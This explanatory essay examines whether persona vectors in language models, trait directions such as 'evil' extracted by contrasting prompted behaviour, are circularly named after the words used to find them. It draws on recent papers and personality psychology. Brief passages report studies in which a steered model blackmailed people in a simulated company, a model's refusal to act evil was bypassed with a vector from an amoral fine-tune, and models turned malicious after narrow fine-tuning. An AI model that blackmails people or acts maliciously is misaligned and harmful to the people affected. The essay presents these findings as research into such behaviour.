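# Circularity in naming language model directions after the trait words used to find them

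## How a trait direction is extracted, and where the trait word enters

A persona vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a large language model's internal state and name after a character trait, such as "evil", "humorous" or "sycophantic" (telling people what they want to hear). Adding the vector to the model's internal state while it writes usually makes its answers show more of the trait. Researchers can also estimate how strongly the trait is present without changing the model, by measuring how far its internal state already lies along the vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues set out the standard method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The researcher supplies a trait and a plain-English description of it, and can automate nearly everything after that.

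A trait vector is named after the word the researcher started with. To find an "evil" vector, a researcher describes evil, has the model act evil, compares the result with the model acting good, and calls the difference "evil". This invites the complaint that the method is circular and could only have returned the word that went in. Whether the complaint holds depends on how the trait word enters each step. Some steps use the word explicitly, others involve it only through other text, and one or two don't involve it at all.

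### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. An activation read from the residual stream at layer 16 is therefore the sum of what the layers up to that point have contributed.

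*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) worked with activations that were lists of 4,096 numbers, from models that were small by current standards. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction as an arrow in that space, ignoring its length. No single axis has to mean anything. The working assumption is that a property like rudeness corresponds to some arrow, usually one not parallel to any axis, and that more of the property puts the activation further along it.

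To say how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$, one takes the projection:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. Dividing by the length of $h$ as well gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

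Researchers were using contrast to find such directions before persona vectors. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) steered a model's output by adding directions to its activations, and Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) treated many kinds of behavior as directions under the name "representation engineering". Nina Rimsky and colleagues (2024) then formalized contrastive activation addition. *EasySteer* (2025) describes this method as subtracting the mean activation over negative examples from the mean over positive ones. Chen and colleagues added a way to generate the examples automatically from only a description of the trait.

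### From a description to prompts and questions

Extracting a trait direction starts with the trait's name and a sentence or two of definition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines "evil" as maliciously setting out to hurt people, manipulate them or make them suffer. The trait word therefore enters at the first step, along with one particular reading of it. This definition covers spite but leaves out indifference to other people's suffering, which many would also call evil.

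A frontier model (one of the strongest available) then uses this description to write pairs of system prompts, a set of questions and a scoring rubric. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused the pipeline for ten personality traits, lists five pairs of prompts and forty questions. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message. In each pair, one prompt is an instruction to show the trait, and the other is an instruction to suppress it or show the opposite. Half of the questions are for building the vector, and the other half are for the final test.

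The trait word is most obvious in the system prompts. The template in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) first tells the model what sort of assistant it is, such as "You are an evil assistant", and then gives an instruction. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) prints a representative positive instruction for each of seven traits, and only three contain the trait word: "evil", "humorous" and "optimistic". The instruction for "sycophantic" tells the model to agree with people's opinions and say what they want to hear, even if that makes its answers somewhat less accurate. The everyday idea of sycophancy still determines the content of this prompt, because the writer was given the trait word even though the instruction doesn't use it.

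To test how much the choice of writer matters, Feng and colleagues had four models write the contrasting prompts, built vectors from each set, and scored the steered models on a personality benchmark. Prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a mean score of 9.60, and prompts from the smallest writer, a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters, led to 8.93. So the method does not depend on one company's model and its phrasing. However, all four writers used the same trait descriptions, so the experiment does not show how much the descriptions contribute.

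The trait description also influences the questions, though less strongly. In the original recipe, the frontier model writes questions for the specific trait, so that the trait has a chance to show. A typical question for "evil" is about what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. It doesn't contain the trait word, and the user seems to want ordinary advice.

That influence can be removed, but doing so can introduce differences in other traits. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built a variant of the recipe for risk-taking and asked the model the same twelve questions for every trait. The questions came from work on the Big Five, the standard five-factor scheme in personality psychology, and three of them concern planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A model playing a bold risk-taker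 will almost inevitably sound spontaneous when discussing a deadline, and one playing a cautious character will sound organized. The responses therefore differed in conscientiousness as well as appetite for risk, although no one had instructed the model to vary conscientiousness.

### The responses and the judge

Next, the model under study answers the questions under each system prompt. The original method collects ten answers for every combination of prompt and question. With twenty questions and five prompts for each side, that makes a thousand answers meant to show the trait and a thousand meant to lack it. Later versions use fewer answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, used 400 in total, one for each pairing of ten prompts with forty questions.

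A second language model, the LLM judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* keeps a response to a trait-eliciting prompt if it scores above 50, and a response to the opposite prompt if it scores below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, like Wu and Henriksson, also require a coherence score of at least 50. The trait word enters directly at this step, because the judge prompt that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print is a single template with a slot for the trait's name. Apart from the name, they change only the definition from one trait to the next. The judge's interpretation of "evil", given that definition, therefore determines which texts can count as evil.

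Kocielnik and colleagues left the filter out, and their published examples show why it is useful. Under both the bold and the cautious prompt, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, began its answer to a question about free afternoons with a disclaimer that it is an AI without personal experiences. A judge would have caught many such responses, but without one they went into both averages and blurred the contrast.

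Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters and found 91% agreement with each. The comparison used pairs in which the judge had scored one text under 20 and the other over 70. These are the easy cases, so we learn little from them about how well the judge scores responses near the filter's cut-off of 50. The agreement also shows only that people and the judge share an everyday sense of which answers sound evil, not what the model's activations have in common when it writes those answers.

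Putting the trait word into the prompt does not guarantee a vector, because the model must also produce answers that pass the trait filter. This counts against the simplest version of the circularity complaint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the recipe on snapshots of OLMo-3-7B taken during training. After 4.2 billion tokens, the model's answers to the "evil" prompts were incoherent. After 8.4 billion, it produced coherent text, but none that passed the trait filter, so the recipe could not produce a vector. The first "evil" vector appeared at 12.6 billion tokens.

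A model can also fail to produce the behavior because it refuses to. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on two open models, and the recipe failed for "evil" on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write positive examples when "evil" was in its system prompt, so the standard recipe had no positive examples to average and returned no direction. Besides specifying the trait, the word triggered refusals, so the failure doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b lacks an internal representation of malice. Wu and Henriksson were able to steer the same model with their own "evil" vector, presumably because they used different prompt wording or sampling settings.

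### The difference in means

Call the responses that survive on the trait side $D^+$ and those on the other side $D^-$. For each response $x$, one averages the residual-stream activations at layer $\ell$ over all the tokens of the response, which gives a single vector $h_\ell(x)$. The persona vector for trait $t$ at that layer is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

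This is the difference in means. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as English grammar, wallets and the fact that an assistant is answering a question. Any average difference between the sets remains, including those the researcher didn't have in mind. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) names topic, writing style and length as things a plain difference in means can pick up, and warns that some imbalance can remain even after a researcher tries to balance the data.

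The trait word does not appear in the formula. The average also excludes the tokens of the system prompt, which is a safeguard because the activations at the word "evil" in "You are an evil assistant" are left out. Wu and Henriksson also computed a version that averages over the prompt tokens, which would include the trait word, but they used the response average in their experiments, as Chen and colleagues had.

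But the safeguard has gaps. When a transformer computes the activation for a response token, it draws on all the earlier text, including the system prompt, so the trait word can affect the response activations even if it doesn't appear in the response. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, it sometimes did appear. A response from Qwen2.5-7B about handling a deadline included the phrase "given my cautious and risk-averse nature", which repeats the adjectives in its system prompt, and the mean included those tokens. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the original filter could have removed such responses. It might also have kept them, since a judge that scores how strongly a trait shows is unlikely to reject a response that states the trait.

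*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds directions from pairs of short sentences that differ only in the final word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Persona vectors come from long free answers in which the model has to act on the instruction, so there is better reason to think they concern behavior. However, those answers also differ in far more ways that nobody controls.

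### Choosing a layer and testing the vector

The formula gives one vector for every layer, and the researcher has to pick. The usual way is to steer with each candidate, i.e. to add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{t,\ell}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 and then multiply it by the typical size of an activation at that layer. This makes their coefficient a fraction of that size and keeps it comparable between snapshots.

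Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at five layers and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results. Averaged over ten traits, the scores were:

| Layer | Mean trait score (0–100) | Score for "careless" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

They chose layer 20. Chia and colleagues picked the layer separately for each trait, taking the one with the highest judged trait expression among those that kept coherence at 50 or above. Under either rule the trait word influences the choice through the judge's rubric, which favors the candidate vector whose effects best match the word. Wu and Henriksson avoided this by fixing a layer near the middle of each model once for all traits, so no judge scored the candidate vectors against the trait word. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise steered at a fixed band of middle layers taken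 from earlier studies.

The last step is the steering test. The model answers the held-out questions with no persona prompt while the researcher adds the vector, and the judge scores the answers again. Feng and colleagues report that the score for "nervous" rose from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at $\alpha = 1$ and 96.8 at $\alpha = 2$, while "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. The model sees no trait word during this test, so the change has to come from the vector, but the judge does see the trait word. Feng and colleagues used held-out questions and GPT-4.1-mini scores both to select the layer and to validate the vectors, which makes the validation somewhat easier to pass than it sounds. They got the same pattern when they repeated the scoring with judges from Anthropic and Google. However, all three judges were asked to score the named trait, and none had to say unprompted what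 had changed.

Steering and projection use the same vector, and it is easy to assume that success at one implies success at the other. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its projection on $v$ by exactly $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$:

$$\frac{(h + \alpha v)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = p + \alpha \lVert v \rVert$$

Adding a direction to a model's activations moves them further along that direction by simple arithmetic, whatever happens to the text. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that make the model express a concept less when added, even though activations from texts that show the concept lie reliably further along them. A direction's name can therefore be accurate for what it detects but wrong for what adding it does to the model's output.

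### A toy example in two coordinates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's activations have two coordinates. The first measures malice, the trait the researcher wants. The second measures a melodramatic tone. A frontier model has written the "evil" prompts, and it has written them the way people write villains, so the answers come out both more malicious and more theatrical than answers to the "good" prompts. Say the prompts shift malice by 1 and melodrama by 2. Everything else cancels in the subtraction, and the difference in means is

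$$v = (1, 2), \qquad \lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

The researcher labels this vector "evil". Going by the geometry, "melodramatic" would be the better name, because the vector's cosine is $2/2.24 \approx 0.89$ with the melodrama axis and $1/2.24 \approx 0.45$ with the malice axis.

The recipe's own checks would not reveal the problem. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds one unit of malice and two of melodrama. A judge with a rubric for evil correctly finds more evil in the output, so the vector passes. Filtering doesn't help either, because it discards answers that lack malice and keeps the theatrical ones. If the judge takes a theatrical manner as a sign of evil, filtering makes the problem worse. More questions and samples only bring the estimate closer to $(1, 2)$, because the fault is a consistent difference between the two sets and doesn't average out.

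The mislabeling causes errors when someone uses the vector to measure how evil an answer is. A calmly malicious answer at $(1, 0)$ has a projection of 0.45, while a harmless, melodramatic answer at $(0, 1)$ has a projection of 0.89, so it scores about twice as high.

In the toy case, making the "good" prompts equally melodramatic solves the problem, because the second coordinate then cancels and the difference in means is $(1, 0)$. But a researcher must first suspect that the prompts differ in melodrama, and they could just as well differ in length, formality, confidence or something with no everyday name.

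The worry about tone is plausible. In one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' positive descriptions for "evil", a character called Alex treats every action as a move on a chessboard and speaks "with a quiet malice". His good counterpart is a natural helper who gives thoughtful advice. Neither description contains the word "evil", but they differ in atmosphere as well as in morals. For a separate batch of malicious stories, the same researchers told the model to avoid dramatic phrasing and metaphor and to write matter-of-factly, which is the kind of control the toy example calls for. It is harder to say how much melodrama the vector from the Alex descriptions contains, because computing a figure like the 0.45 requires knowing the malice axis in advance, and in a real model the recipe was supposed to find that axis.

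## Four ways the trait word can decide the result

In the toy example, the label was wrong because the "evil" prompts produced melodrama as well as malice. The circularity complaint is the stronger claim that the label gives no information about the model, because no other label was possible. This complaint conflates four ways the result can depend on the trait word, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

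### Naming, selection, evaluation and category

A direction has a *naming dependency* when part of it comes from the text of the trait word rather than the behavior the word asks for. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains a pure case. To get vectors for 500 concepts, the researchers gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns. Only the word differs between the prompts, so naming the vector after it just records which word was used.

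Persona vectors come from behavior, so they should contain less of the trait word, but probably still some. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) studied traits that leak into output with no apparent connection to them, such as strings of digits, and broke down the trait's effect on the model's last hidden state. Six directions for general concepts explained 15% of the variance, 65 times what a random set would explain. The effect also aligned with the model's stored vector for the trait word itself, with a cosine of 0.32, against 0.006 for other traits' words. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the trait word, 55% of that word signal remained, presumably because other tokens already contained it. These percentages may not apply to persona vectors, but they add to the doubt that leaving the prompt's tokens out of the average is enough to remove the word.

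A *selection dependency* arises when a judge who knows the trait word decides which responses count. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) generated 2,400 responses on each side for every trait, and kept a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) kept only responses that scored above 70 or below 30. A trait needed ten of each to stay in the study, and 385 of 414 did. Selection therefore removes whole traits as well as single responses, leaving the traits where the model's acting matched the judge's idea of the word. Studies that use the resulting vectors inherit the dependency. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used seven trait directions from the standard recipe to compare kinds of advice, and warned that they are "not independent of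 automated judging".

In an *evaluation dependency*, the description that produced the direction also sets the standard for scoring its effects. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "evaluation circularity", and address it with human raters. Three experts scored 200 responses without knowing how strongly the researchers had steered each one, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as human experts do. But because the experts used the same rubric, their agreement with the judge couldn't reveal a fault in it. This is of some concern because the description of "careless" includes being spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, so a rater who follows it closely would give a cheerful improviser a high score for carelessness.

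The *category dependency* is the hardest to notice. No step of the recipe can return the answer "there is no such trait" or "these are two traits". Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a model's "evil" responses are cruel and the rest are scheming, and that cruelty and scheming shift the average activation by $a$ and $b$. The difference in means is then

$$v = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

This is one vector, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, and $q$ is one half, $v$ has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Steering with $v$ would make the model both crueler and more scheming, and a judge scoring its responses for evil would give them high scores.

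Risk-taking may be a real case of one word covering several traits. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire that measures risk-taking domain by domain, because its designers started from the finding that people's appetite for risk differs between domains. The recipe still returns one direction for "risk-taking". It also returns directions for categories that barely exist. The scales in Geng and colleagues' study came from the public, and some are fan jokes, such as "Coke–Pepsi" and "plastic–wooden", which both passed the filter and got directions. Nothing in the extraction marked them as odd. The researchers could tell only because they had human ratings, which carried little signal on these scales.

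To see how the four differ, suppose a researcher replaces "evil" in every prompt with a made-up word but keeps the definition. The text of the word can no longer get into the direction, but the judge still picks the responses. Suppose the researcher then stops using the judge to filter responses, and asks raters to describe what steering changed without telling them the trait. Selection and evaluation no longer depend on the word. The result still depends on the category, because the researcher is still looking for one direction to match one everyday notion.

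### The circularity argument

With these distinctions in hand, we can set out the complaint as an argument:

1. The trait word fixes the contrast between the two sets of responses.
2. The contrast fixes the direction.
3. The trait word also fixes the test that the direction has to pass.
4. So the recipe would have produced a direction that passes as "evil" whatever the model was like.
5. A result that would have come out whatever the model was like is not evidence about the model.
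6. So the label "evil" is not evidence that the model has the trait.

**Premise 1** is too strong. The word fixes the contrast the researcher intends, but other contrasts are usually present too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds answer format and task framing to the unintended differences already described. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) compared an instruction to judge a dilemma by a named ethical theory with a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons. The instructions differ in which theory the model should use and in whether it should use one at all. A vector built from them contains both differences but is named after only one. This undermines the label, but it isn't circularity, because a circular method would return what was put into it.

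**Premise 2** is true as arithmetic, since the difference in means depends on nothing but the responses and the activations. The trouble is that the model supplies both. Xu and Sun built vectors for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Any two such vectors split exactly into a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$:

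$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

For two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$ between them, the part specific to each carries a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of its squared length. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, that fraction was 5–8%, a cosine of roughly 0.84 to 0.90, so the vectors for two theories that philosophers treat as rivals pointed in nearly the same direction. The shared part resembled a generic request to apply some ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, made the same way, had much less in common.

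Nobody could have predicted this from the four words. It also showed up in the text, with no judge involved. At the lower steering strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers, though in one of the three models most of these were the model's unsteered answers. So the contrast fixes the direction only for a given model, and how that model responds to the contrast is a finding.

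Premise 3 describes the standard method fairly, but studies can depart from it. Geng and colleagues tested their directions against ratings that people had made before the study, for other purposes.

### What can fail

The argument fails at **Premise 4** because the recipe can go wrong at every stage. Zeng and colleagues classed 6 of their 106 combinations of trait and model as "intractable", meaning either that they couldn't extract a direction or that the direction hardly changed anything. The clearest case of failed extraction is gpt-oss-20b, which refused to play evil.

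Steering can also have little effect. In Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues' vectors for nine traits of an AI agent, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", raised the judge's score by less than 4 points on average, while vectors for general personality traits raised it by 21. The model already showed the agent traits without steering. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two models with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered models reread the resulting text to see whether it lay further along the same vector. This test is lenient because it uses the same vector for steering and measuring. The larger model passed it for 48 concepts and the smaller one for only 36.

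A direction can also be misleading when applied to new material. Geng and colleagues projected the dialogue of fictional characters onto their trait directions and compared the resulting profiles with human ratings. For 7% of characters, the two were negatively correlated. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector to favor correct answers and applied it to questions about social bias and safety. The vector favored whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. The name "correct" therefore fit only as long as the model was mostly right, while "what the model already believes" would have fit whether it was right or wrong.

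These failures don't fully clear the recipe of circularity, because none of them shows that the model lacks the trait. After the standard extraction failed on gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added the vector to the original model. The original's evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the best setting, so the standard extraction had failed only because it couldn't get samples.

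**Premise 5** is sound if we are careful about "whatever the model was like". Let $E$ be the event that the recipe yields a direction that passes its tests, $H$ the hypothesis that this direction tracks malice, and $R$ some rival hypothesis. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

How strongly success supports the label depends on the first fraction on the right, and so on the choice of rival $R$. If $R$ is "nothing in the model responds to this contrast in a usable way", success is unlikely under $R$, so observing it gives the label some support. If $R$ is "the direction tracks a theatrical manner that this model adopts whenever it plays a villain", the direction would pass the tests about as easily as one that tracked the trait. The fraction is then close to 1, and success gives almost no reason to prefer the label to $R$.

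On the dilemmas Xu and Sun used for development, three of their interventions raised the target theory's score enough to meet a preset standard of usefulness, but the vector for the competing theory raised it almost exactly as much.

So the argument needs a weaker premise 4 and a weaker conclusion. Given the word "evil", the recipe can return an "evil" direction or no direction, but it can't return a "theatrical" one. The label is evidence that something in the model responds to the contrast, but hardly any evidence that "evil" describes it better than a neighboring word would. The problem is mostly the category dependency, and the more familiar complaint that the word leaks into the vector is secondary.

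### The learned-concept defense

A defender of the labels can accept all this and still object that the trait word is not arbitrary. Language models learn from text by people who sort conduct into evil and decent, flattering and frank. To predict what an evil character will do next, a model has to learn what tends to go with the word "evil". The model then has the folk category, as the researcher does, and the word is a fair way to locate it. On this view, the category dependency does little harm because the researcher and the model got their categories from the same source.

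Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They asked whether traits relate to each other in a model as they do in human judgment. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. Two traits count as close if characters who rate high on one tend to rate high on the other. For the model, they extracted a direction for each scale from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and correlated the directions with one another. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the human and model measures of closeness correlate at 0.77. Leaving out near-synonyms lowers this only to 0.71. The two main axes among the model's directions correspond to intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists found in 1968 in people's impressions of each other.

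The researchers put in "forgiving" and "cheery" separately, and the formula contains no information that the two go together, so the match with the human ratings is hard to dismiss as circular. Some of the human structure did get in through the prompts, though. They named a character to imitate, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and the researchers had chosen these characters from the top of the same human ratings. Traits that shared top-rated characters therefore had similar prompts. Without the names, the correlation on 220 comparable traits fell from 0.78 to 0.64, which is still far beyond chance.

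The result could also depend on the trait names, because words for related traits have related meanings, and vectors that merely contained those words would show a similar pattern. The dialogue test is evidence against this. The characters' lines contain almost no trait words, yet their projected profiles still correlated with the human ratings, with a median of 0.33 over all 385 traits and 0.40 over the 195 best-behaved ones.

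This seems enough to show that trait words are familiar to at least this model, but it doesn't show that any particular vector captures only the trait it is named after. If the vectors for hostile traits all included the same amount of melodrama, they would still be close together and far from the vectors for kind traits, so the overall match could still hold. The defense supports using "evil" to start the search, but the toy researcher also started from a word the model understood and got a vector that was mostly melodrama.

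### Having the concept and having the disposition

Even if the defense is right that the "evil" direction is the model's concept of evil, the model may not be disposed to act that way. A concept lets someone recognize, describe and imitate a thing, as a crime novelist can with evil, while a disposition is a standing tendency to act that way across many situations without being asked. The positive examples in the recipe come from a model instructed to play evil, so they show that it can. Whether it has that disposition depends on how far along the direction its activations lie when nobody has asked for evil. Zeng and colleagues found that "impolite" was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, and they define a steerable trait as one the model does *not* strongly show by default.

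Researchers have argued this point most fully about emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. The researchers called the phenomenon "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything.

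Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this goes too far. Fear in an animal narrows attention and speeds up some decisions, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganization in the model, and conclude that the vectors are better described as semantic representations of emotion concepts than as emotional states.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) explains how a mere concept could lead a language model to commit blackmail. The model uses its concepts to predict text, so strengthening one will change the text whether or not the state belongs to the model. It can represent fear and attribute it to a character in a story or to the user. The blackmail result therefore may not show that the state is the model's own. For Zare, evidence of that would be structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances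 and that human emotion concepts don't fully explain. Zare also holds that character requires something like a body to regulate, continuity over time and an integrated model of the self. One can find these requirements too strict and still accept the point about attribution.

Geng and colleagues found that their directions picked up how a character talks. Little John's blunt lines came out as cold and self-interested, though people rate him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk came out as studious. When a character's manner of speaking differs from their personality, the projection seems to follow the manner. Questionnaires have a similar weakness, according to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), because a model can rate itself from a self-image without committing to an action.

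The strongest defense of the labels is that some of these directions matter even when nobody has mentioned the trait. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) rely on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers about unrelated things. Several groups found that this training shifts the model along an "evil" or "toxic" direction, and Chen and colleagues found the shift using vectors extracted by the standard recipe. The training data contained code and no instruction to be evil. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this training can't have taught the model malicious views on medicine and politics, so the model must already have had the means to produce them, and the direction acts as a gateway to those means. They understand a persona as a stable set of dispositions that can be identified again in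 other contexts.

This is more than a novelist's concept of cruelty would do, since we would say that a novelist who became cruel after a month of writing bad code had more than the concept. But the evidence can still be read in two ways. Beckmann and Butlin see a stable profile in the persona-vector work, while Zare cites the same work to show that a persona is a setting that others can adjust. They disagree about what a disposition has to withstand. If it must persist under pressure, a trait that a single added vector can reverse seems not to qualify, but the misaligned models do have one if it only has to produce consistent behavior while it is in place. Neither reading shows that "evil" is the right name for the direction, because a direction can play this role in behavior even if "evil" describes it only roughly.

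### Three things a label can claim

When a paper calls something "the evil vector", it could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What would make it false | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers made it with this word | A clerical error | Reading the method |
| It raises scores for this word | No rise, or no more than a random vector gives | Steering and a judge |
| It is this trait | A rival label that fits as well or better | Comparison with rivals, on behavior the trait word did not shape |

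If a vector's name means only that the vector was made with that word, the name is always accurate but not very informative. Xu and Sun call this an operational definition, meaning one that defines a thing by the procedure that produces it. They add that validity also requires the vector to change the named trait more than it changes neighboring traits.

The claim that a vector raises scores for a trait word is a causal claim about a model and a judge, and it can be false. In one of the three models Xu and Sun tested, some of the vectors built for utilitarianism lowered the utilitarian score, so only their construction justified the name. The tone vectors did better, each moving the answers toward its own tone. At twice their natural strength, the optimistic and pessimistic vectors differed clearly in all three models, with between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of simply asking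 for the tone.

Most readers will hear the claim that the direction *is this trait*, which suggests that this direction, and not some other, is responsible for the behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that calling a vector a representation of a concept assumes this uniqueness. The claim also leaves open whether "the trait" means the concept or the disposition.

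Raising the score on questions written to bring out a trait is weak evidence that a vector represents a disposition. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) sets two stronger conditions. The vector should change how the model responds in a separate and varied set of situations, and it should then change the model's performance on social tasks that were not designed to measure personality. If a vector for "evil" met both conditions, we would have much better reason to think it represents conduct. We would still have to show that "evil" describes it better than "theatrical" and the other rival words.

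## The same problem in personality tests, brain imaging and thermometry

Long before anyone extracted an "evil" vector, researchers in other fields had to work out whether they had found something or had only got back the words and choices they started with. Personality psychologists have argued about this for decades, because most of their data comes from people using trait words to judge other people. An LLM judge does much the same thing when it scores a response for "evil".

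### Trait ratings and the meanings of trait words

In the 1960s and 1970s, the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that the traits psychologists found in personality ratings came largely from language. Suppose raters who call a man dominant also tend to call him extraverted. Dominant and extraverted acts may really go together. Or the two words may be close in meaning, so that a rater who remembers only part of what the man did fills in the rest based on that similarity. Shweder and D'Andrade called this second effect systematic distortion.

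Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe studies that compared how often behaviors occurred together in observers' on-the-spot counts, how strongly the same behaviors correlated in the observers' later ratings from memory, and how similar people judged the words for them to be. Across seven studies, the pattern in the memory ratings correlated 0.75 on average with word similarity. The pattern in the counts correlated only 0.26 with word similarity and about 0.25 with the memory ratings. In a 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, for example, the correlation between loud expressions of delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was 0.08 in the observers' records but 0.92 in the later ratings.

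If Shweder and D'Andrade were right, the behaviors called "extraverted" went together more in the meanings of English words than in how the boys actually behaved. This matches the category dependency, because the grouping of behaviors comes from the everyday word.

Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that counts of simple behaviors are a poor measure of complex traits. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but said this didn't matter, because they were testing memory and needed something simple to test it against. Romer and Revelle pointed out that observers on the spot usually ticked only the label that fit best, whereas the later ratings scored everyone on every label. If an observer ticks one of eight labels each time, and uses all of them equally often, any two labels will correlate at −1/7. This includes "dominant" and "extraverted", which should correlate at 0.71 according to the model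 of interpersonal traits that Romer and Revelle used. So the low correlations in the counts could have come from the recording form.

To test this, they had eight graduate students read 32 one-line descriptions of imaginary men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting", and later rate the men from memory. Four students made their immediate records by picking the best label for each description. Their results reproduced the distortion pattern, with word similarity matching the memory ratings (0.67) better than the immediate records (0.40). The other four scored every description on all eight labels. Their immediate records matched word similarity slightly better (0.71) than their memory ratings did (0.63), so there was no sign that memory had added distortion.

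The experiment shows that the form alone can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the seven studies. The students also received the "behavior" as trait adjectives, so it is unsurprising that word meanings structured even their immediate records. *Correlational bias in observer ratings* is better evidence about the raters. In its experiment, 50 people rated fictitious persons to whom the researchers had assigned traits that correlated positively, negatively or not at all. The raters' assumptions about which traits go together still affected the correlations in their ratings.

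Romer and Revelle don't claim that word meaning can be removed from the ratings. An observer can't record "giving praise" without deciding that a smile or a pat on the back counts as praise, and the same acts partly count as encouragement. We should therefore expect correlations to follow word meaning when people use words correctly. The disagreement is more about whether vocabulary's influence on the ratings is a mistake than about whether it exists.

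How much the circularity matters may depend on the kind of word. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, distinguish verbs that describe behavior from adjectives that describe traits, and argue that similarity of meaning doesn't affect ratings that use the verbs. This would be a reason to ask an LLM judge whether a response recommends keeping a lost wallet rather than how evil it is.

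The dispute also affects the best evidence for the learned-concept defense, because Geng and colleagues used human ratings made from memory on adjective scales. The match between those ratings and the model's directions is good evidence that the model encodes people's ideas about which traits go together. It is much weaker evidence that those ideas accurately describe how people or the model behave.

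### Findings that follow from definitions

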